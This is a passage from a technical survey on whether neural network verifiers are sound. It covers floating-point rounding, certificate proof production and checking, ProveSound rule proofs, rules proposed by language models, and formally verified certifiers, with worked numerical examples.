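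Quantised networks avoid the problem by using only multiples of some fixed step. If the total rounding error is always less than half a step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. In the simplest case, the values are whole numbers, and float32 additions are exact in any order as long as no partial sum exceeds 16,777,216. However, users have to train a new network instead of keeping the one they had. In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered robust training and verification of such networks relatively unexplored.

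Murray keeps the ordinary network and adds an allowance for rounding to the certificate. The new check approves an input only if

m − L·r − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is the deployed margin at the starting input and r is the radius. E₁ limits the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ limits the rounding error in the margin anywhere in the region. The proof steps from the deployed margin at the starting input to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at another input, and finally to the deployed margin at that other input. The three subtractions pay for the three steps.

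The certifier computes E₁ and E₂ one layer at a time. It multiplies the largest possible error from the previous layer by the most that the current layer can magnify it, then adds the current layer's own rounding error. These limits hold for any order of addition, but only if a separate check at every layer confirms that no number grows too large for the format.

This is the most convincing remedy so far, because it covers the deployed network and takes only milliseconds per input. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. It certified slightly fewer inputs than before on most networks and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10. Measuring the difference between float32 and float64 runs before deployment recovered most of the lost CIFAR-10 certifications. But the method applies only to fully connected networks with activations that cause no rounding, which excludes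 sigmoid and tanh. In float16, the error limits grow too large for it to certify anything useful.

### A sound constraint solver

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a solver that rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs. JET treats the network and the negated property as constraints on real numbers. It narrows each variable's interval by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If that doesn't settle the question, it tests the midpoint of the region as a possible counterexample, halves the widest input range and repeats. It returns "unknown" if pieces narrower than a millionth remain undecided.

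They compared JET with four other verifiers on nine instances from SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logic formulas. Each run had a five-minute limit, with the opening attacks switched off.

| Verifier | Correct "verified" | "Falsified" | False verification | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
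| PyRAT, CPU with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

α,β-CROWN's clean record on this benchmark in the competition came from a configuration that paired an attack with a mixed-integer solver.

The table doesn't support Tsao and Talbot's conclusion that JET demonstrated its soundness, because JET never reported "verified" and so could not have given a false verification. The argument for its soundness is based on its design.

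Rounding is a plausible cause of the other tools' false verifications, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. If the networks use the encoding described earlier, their counterexamples lie exactly on the decision boundary, where even a tiny error could lead a tool to report a false proof. Comparing PyRAT's CPU and GPU versions doesn't settle the question, because the CPU version ran out of time on the two instances that the GPU version got wrong. Running the tools again in float64 would be a better test. If the false verifications remained, rounding would be a less likely explanation.

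The same paper reports that Gurobi's solution to a system of trigonometric equations fell outside another solver's guaranteed intervals by about 0.00000000000003. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but a gap this small would change a verdict only if the margin were equally small.

### Setting the tolerance in a containment check

When a sampled value falls just outside its bound, whether this counts as a fault depends on the claim under test.

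If the developer claims that the verifier is sound for the deployed network, the tolerance should be zero. The tester runs the network in the software that users will run, and any output outside the verifier's bounds refutes the claim.

For the weaker claim about the exact network, the tester needs to know how far the sampled run itself may be wrong. Murray's analysis includes a standard limit that holds for any order of addition. If a neuron adds n products w₁z₁ to wₙzₙ, the rounding error is at most

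((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

apart from a negligible term for numbers near zero. Here u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in float64. Take a neuron with 3,072 inputs whose products have absolute values that add up to 50. The limit is about 0.009 in float32 and 0.00000000002 in float64. In later layers, the tester also has to include the error that arrives from earlier ones.

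A bound that is too low by 0.005 could therefore pass the check in float32 but not in float64. The best response to a small excess is to rerun the check in float64, which can hold every float32 weight exactly and so leaves the network unchanged. If the excess remains, the bound is wrong for the exact network. If it disappears, the tester should still record it, because the deployed value was outside the bound.

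| Tolerance | Main drawback | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, on the deployed network | Can't separate a wrong rule from rounding | Nothing at the inputs tried |
| One fixed number, such as 0.0001 | False alarms where a layer adds many large values | Serious faults where the values are small |
| Worst-case limit in float32 | Very wide for large layers | Any fault smaller than the limit |
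| A percentile of measured rounding errors | False alarms on the rare runs with larger errors | Faults no larger than ordinary rounding |
| Worst-case limit in float64, after a rerun | Needs a second run | Violations that occur only in the deployed network |

The competition checks counterexamples with a fixed tolerance, which is convenient when one rule has to serve many networks. A tester who works on one network can choose a better tolerance. *TAO* combines worst-case limits with percentiles of measured errors, set separately for each type of operation. Percentiles are risky on a network from an untrusted source, because a manipulated network may have large rounding errors on every run. The tester would then treat those errors as normal and set the tolerance too high.

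The verifier may also have rounded its own bounds in the wrong direction. If its developers claim only that it is sound in real arithmetic, the tester should also run it in float64, where possible, before concluding that a rule is wrong. The tester can also double a small radius. This should roughly double the excess if a ReLU rule is wrong, because that error usually grows with the width of the interval. Rounding error should change little, because it depends mainly on the size of the numbers in the sum, which hardly changes when the radius is small.

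## Proving the verifier's reasoning correct

A proof can show that a verifier is sound, within the limits of what the proof covers, which no number of passed tests can do. Checking the proof requires neither a second verifier nor a known answer. The proof may cover one verdict, the verifier's mathematical rules, or its code. A proof of one verdict, usually called a certificate, shows that one property holds on one network, even if the verifier that produced it has many bugs. A proof about a rule shows, for example, that the ReLU transformer gives correct bounds on every network. A proof about code covers the program that people run.

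### Certificates for a single verdict

A "verified" verdict means that no input satisfies both constraints of lying in the region and having a margin of zero or less. If the constraints are linear, a short proof that they have no solution consists of multiplying each inequality by a nonnegative number and adding the results to get a false statement. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution.

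Take the small example, with margin 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), at r = 0.6. On the right half of the region the margin is 0.8 − x, so a counterexample there would have to satisfy

x ≤ 0.6 and −x ≤ −0.8.

Multiplying both by 1 and adding gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false. The certificate for this half is the two multipliers, 1 and 1.

At r = 1 the property fails, and the same sum gives 0 ≤ 0.2, which is true. No other multipliers can produce a contradiction, because x = 0.9 satisfies both inequalities. A verifier that wrongly reports "verified" therefore can't produce a valid certificate for that result, whatever caused the mistake.

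For a longer list of constraints, written Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of multipliers λ with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Finding λ may take a solver a long time, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

A ReLU network becomes linear once we fix every ReLU as on or off. The certificate for a whole instance is therefore a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with one list of multipliers at each leaf. In the small example, the tree has two leaves, one for each half of the region.

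*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for neural networks. The method stores the constraints as equations between variables that have upper and lower bounds. In the example, the equation is m + x − 0.8 = 0, where m is the margin. Since m is at most 0 and x is at most 0.6, the left-hand side is at most −0.2 and can't equal zero. On a larger network, the multipliers at a leaf combine many such equations into a single impossible one.

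The verifier collects the multipliers as it works. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), it keeps two vectors for every variable and updates them whenever it tightens a bound.

Some bounds come from the ReLUs and don't follow from the linear constraints alone. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), one neuron's input is −2 times the output of another ReLU. That input is never positive, so the neuron's own output is 0. For each such step, the proof records the new bound, the earlier bound it came from, and the multipliers that justify the earlier bound.

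The checker tests every leaf of the tree. Isac and colleagues explain that if rounding error led the verifier to a false "verified", the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. A checker that requires both cases of every split also catches a verifier that leaves out parts of the region.

### What certificates cost and what they leave out

A certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Suppose a verifier splits 20 levels deep on every path and stores 1,000 multipliers at each leaf. The certificate for one instance then has about a million leaves and, at eight bytes per multiplier, takes up about 8 gigabytes.

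*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents algorithms that remove unnecessary parts of a proof. The best one made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. In the invented case above, this would leave a proof of about 1.5 to 5 gigabytes, though one more level of splits would double that size.

Producing certificates also slows down the verifier. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that proof mechanisms don't support some of a verifier's optimisations, so the verifier has to turn them off when it produces proofs. A user may therefore get certificates only for instances that the slower mode can finish.

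Farkas multipliers combine linear constraints, so they could not have directly certified the problems containing products of variables that Marabou passed to Gurobi on the 2023 vision transformers. But a user who required certificates would at least have noticed that those 200 "verified" verdicts had none.

### Who checks the checker

Isac and colleagues propose that users trust the checker, since it does little more than walk through a tree and add up columns of numbers. This is reasonable because a fault is much easier to find in a short program than in a full verifier. But a checker can also have bugs and rounding errors.

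*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) deals with rounding by checking every certificate in exact fractions. The solver that finds the multipliers can still be approximate, because its errors can't cause a false claim to be accepted. They can, however, cause a correct claim to be rejected. Suppose the constraints are 3x ≤ 1.8 and −x ≤ −0.8, which contradict each other. Multiplying them by 1/3 and 1 and adding the results cancels x and proves the contradiction. If the solver returns 0.3333 instead of 1/3, the sum has −0.0001x on the left, and the exact checker rejects the certificate. The tool then has to repair the multipliers or give up the proof.

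The same paper allows a verifier to reuse a certified result elsewhere in its search. This would make methods such as Elsaleh and colleagues' safer. If each reused combination of ReLU states comes with a certificate, the checker can detect any that the verifier ruled out by mistake.

To deal with bugs in the checker, researchers have proved the checker correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) does this in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The proof uses a version of Farkas' lemma about linear polynomials. In the small example, any counterexample on the right half would make 0.6 − x and x − 0.8 both at least zero. But their sum is −0.2 for every x, so no counterexample exists there.

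Soundness needs one direction of the lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution, and Imandra has confirmed that direction. The work also includes a procedure for converting 2022-format certificates to the new format, so developers don't have to change how their verifier writes proofs.

### Proofs about a smaller network

Large networks produce large certificates, and many verifiers cope with large networks by replacing them with smaller ones. Elboher and colleagues want to certify that step too. Their proof has two parts:

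- The property holds on the smaller network.
- If it holds on the smaller network, it also holds on the original.

Marabou can already write the proof about the smaller network. The new work concerns the link between the two networks.

The smaller network comes from CORA, a verifier that merges neurons with similar ranges. Suppose one neuron's output a lies between 0.9 and 1.0, another's output b lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and together they contribute 2a − b to the input of a neuron in the next layer. This contribution always lies between 1.8 − 1.05 = 0.75 and 2.0 − 0.95 = 1.05. CORA can delete both neurons and add the interval [0.75, 1.05] to the next neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs. For each input, the smaller network then outputs a set of values that contains the original network's output.

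The algorithm first runs any fast verifier on the smaller network, without proofs. It tries to build both parts of the certificate only if the answer is "verified". If it can't build them, it makes the smaller network more detailed and tries again. An unsound fast verifier can therefore waste time but can't make the algorithm certify a false result.

Elboher and colleagues expect this proposal to produce much smaller proofs, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the evaluation for later. A network with intervals for biases isn't an ordinary network, so they also have to translate it into a problem that Marabou accepts.

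### Proving a rule for every network

A certificate proves only one verdict, so each new instance needs its own. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* instead presents ProveSound, a program for proving that a verifier's rules are sound. The user writes each rule, called an abstract transformer, in ConstraintFlow, a small language for this purpose. ProveSound then tries to prove that the rule is sound on every network up to a certain layer width.

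This is possible because a rule involves only a few neurons at a time. To check a ReLU rule, ProveSound builds a symbolic network that contains the ReLU's input, its output and any earlier neurons that appear in the rule. The values and bounds of these neurons are unknowns. ProveSound assumes that the old bounds are correct and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the new ones could be wrong.

The usual upper line for a ReLU whose input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, is u(x − l)/(u − l). On [−r, r] this is the sound line x/2 + r/2 from the earlier sections. Z3 has to determine whether any l, u and x put ReLU(x) above the line. No values do, because when x is zero or more, the line exceeds ReLU(x) = x by −l(u − x)/(u − l), which is never negative, and when x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the line is at or above 0. For the faulty line x/2 + r/4, Z3 could return r = 1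 and x = 1, where the line is below ReLU(x).

One proof can also cover a family of rules. A verifier can use c·x as the lower bound on a ReLU for any slope c between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN chooses c by gradient descent. ProveSound can prove the bound sound for every c in that range at once, so soundness doesn't depend on which one the optimiser picks.

Some rules contain a loop. DeepPoly, for example, tightens its bounds by substituting bounds layer by layer, back to the input, and the number of layers isn't known when ProveSound checks the rule. The user has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true after every substitution. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so the proof fails if the invariant is wrong. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may reject a sound rule.

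The table gives Z3's time in seconds to prove the correct rules of several methods. A dash means that the paper gives no time.

| Method | ReLU | Weighted sum, up to 2,048 inputs | Max pooling, up to 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | 541 | 4 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 0.5 | 855 | 365 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 376 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | – | 11 |
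| Vegas, backward pass | 0.6 | 25 | – |

These times are short for something developers need to do once per rule. Short times matter most when somebody modifies a published method, because the original pen-and-paper proof may no longer apply. ProveSound took under three seconds to prove each main rule of two such variants of DeepPoly, one that stops substituting after two layers and one that reuses stored bounds from earlier layers.

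ProveSound also detected the faults that the researchers had planted at random, although finding some of them took longer than proving a correct rule. A fault in DeepZ's max-pooling rule took half an hour to find. The experiments don't show how often the published rules of real tools are wrong, since all the faults were artificial.

The size limits exclude some ordinary networks. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 input values, which is above the limit of 2,048, though the researchers did measure proof times for weighted sums with up to 8,192 inputs, which covers most layers these methods handle. The pooling limit of 10 allows a 3-by-3 window but not a 4-by-4 one. The number of layers is not limited. Sigmoid and tanh are left out because questions about them may be undecidable, meaning no program could answer all of them.

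A larger gap is that ProveSound checks the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, not the verifier's own code. It proved DeepPoly's rule for average pooling in 0.4 seconds. Such a proof would not have caught the pooling fault that SoundnessBench exposed in auto_LiRPA, because the library's code used the wrong distance for each move of the window. A compiler now turns ConstraintFlow rules into executable programs, so developers can narrow the gap by running the proved rule itself, but they then have to trust the compiler.

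### Rules proposed by a language model

When nobody has published a rule for an operation in a network, a developer who writes one has no earlier rule to compare it with. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* describes an attempt to automate writing such rules. A language model proposes several rules in ConstraintFlow, another model repairs syntax errors, and ProveSound accepts or rejects each candidate. If ProveSound rejects them all, the least unsound one goes back to the model with its counterexamples.

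The paper's main example is HardSigmoid, which outputs 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and rises linearly in between. For an input range such as [−4, 4], Llama 4 Maverick proposed the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the upper and the lower bound. At x = −3 this lower bound is 0.125, but the function returns 0. For this range, (x + 4)/7 is a sound upper bound and (x + 3)/7 is a sound lower bound.

The cost function measures the violation at sampled inputs, here the whole numbers from −4 to 4, gives more weight to places where the function is steep, and takes the largest result. For this candidate the cost was 0.014 on [−4, 4] and 0.023 on the worst of the three ranges tried.

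The researchers prove that the search ends in a sound rule if every step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. With their minimum decrease of 0.0001, a search starting at a cost of 0.023 would take at most 230 steps. But a language model isn't guaranteed to keep finding improvements, so in practice the search stops after a maximum number of attempts. A cost of zero at the sampled inputs doesn't prove that a rule is sound, so the proof of soundness depends on ProveSound.

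All four models eventually found a sound rule for HardSigmoid. GPT-5 needed no counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more. The paper claims that no globally sound DeepPoly rule existed for HardSigmoid, but the earlier ProveSound paper lists one that took 2.2 seconds to prove, so the operation already had a baseline.

GELU and ELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, are closer to a true case of no baseline. Here the automatic check was missing, because Z3 can't handle their exponentials and related functions. The researchers checked GPT-5's rules by hand, and at least one of the rules they describe is wrong. They state that GELU always increases, so its values on [l, u] must lie between GELU(l) and GELU(u). In fact GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises:

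| x | GELU(x) |
|---|---|
| −2 | −0.0455 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 |
| −0.1 | −0.0460 |

On [−2, −0.1], the rule as described gives a lower bound of −0.0455, which is far too high. Suppose the margin is GELU(x) + 0.1. A verifier that relied on this bound would compute that the margin is at least 0.05 and report "verified", but at x = −0.75 the margin is −0.07. The rule's sloping bounds are sound, so a tool that used only those would not make this mistake.

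Such an error can't be detected from the published precision figures. On digit classifiers of the same size, with the same training method and radius, the GELU rule certified 94% of correctly classified images and the ELU rule 14%. Differences between the networks may explain this gap, but a bound that is too tight would also raise the GELU figure. Running GELU on a few inputs would have exposed the fault, so it is worth testing a rule even after someone has proved it by hand.

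### Verifiers with proved code

Developers can rule out a gap between the rule and the program by proving the program itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this in Dafny, a language whose tools check that a program meets its specification.

The certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks and only one kind of property, robustness. It computes Lipschitz bounds, like the constant L in the previous section, once per network and then checks each output against them. The Dafny proof covers both stages.

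This design avoids case splits, which keeps the program short enough to prove correct but can make it imprecise. A simple Lipschitz bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. In the small example, each of the two layers has a factor of √2, so the bound is 2, although the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At x = 0, where the margin is 0.8, a certifier that used this bound would certify radii only up to 0.4, half the critical radius. A method that trains networks to have small Lipschitz bounds inspired the design, which will probably work best on networks trained that way.

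Proving the code of an existing verifier correct would be much harder. The ProveSound paper calls Dafny unsuitable for libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN, which are large, use general-purpose languages, and mix the mathematics with low-level programming. A proved checker looks like a better compromise for such tools, because only the checker needs a proof and the verifier can stay as large and fast as its developers like.

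### What users still have to trust

Each of these proofs depends on other software and on a correct statement of the problem.

| What the proof covers | Software to trust | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, with an ordinary checker | The checker | Constraints that describe the wrong network or region |
| One verdict, with a checker proved in Imandra | Imandra | The same |
| A rule, with ProveSound | ProveSound and Z3 | A wrong definition of an operation, or verifier code that departs from the rule |
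| A program, with Dafny | Dafny, its compiler and the solver behind it | A specification that leaves out something users need |

A specification can be wrong in small ways. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, a certificate closes a case by proving that the margin is at least zero. That is correct only if a margin of exactly zero counts as safe. In the small example, zero counts as a violation, so the same certificate would wrongly approve r = 0.8.

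Rounding in the deployed network can also break a property that somebody has proved in exact arithmetic, as Murray's counterexamples showed.

The easiest fault to overlook is an error in translating the network and property files into constraints. Suppose a verifier reads the small example's radius of 0.81 as 0.7938, which is 2% too small. It then looks for a counterexample with x ≤ 0.7938 and x ≥ 0.8, finds none, and writes a certificate with the multipliers 1 and 1. Adding the two constraints gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.0062, so even a correct checker accepts the certificate if it is given these constraints. But x = 0.805 is a counterexample within the true radius. To catch this error, the checker has to build the constraints from the original files with code that it doesn't share with the verifier.
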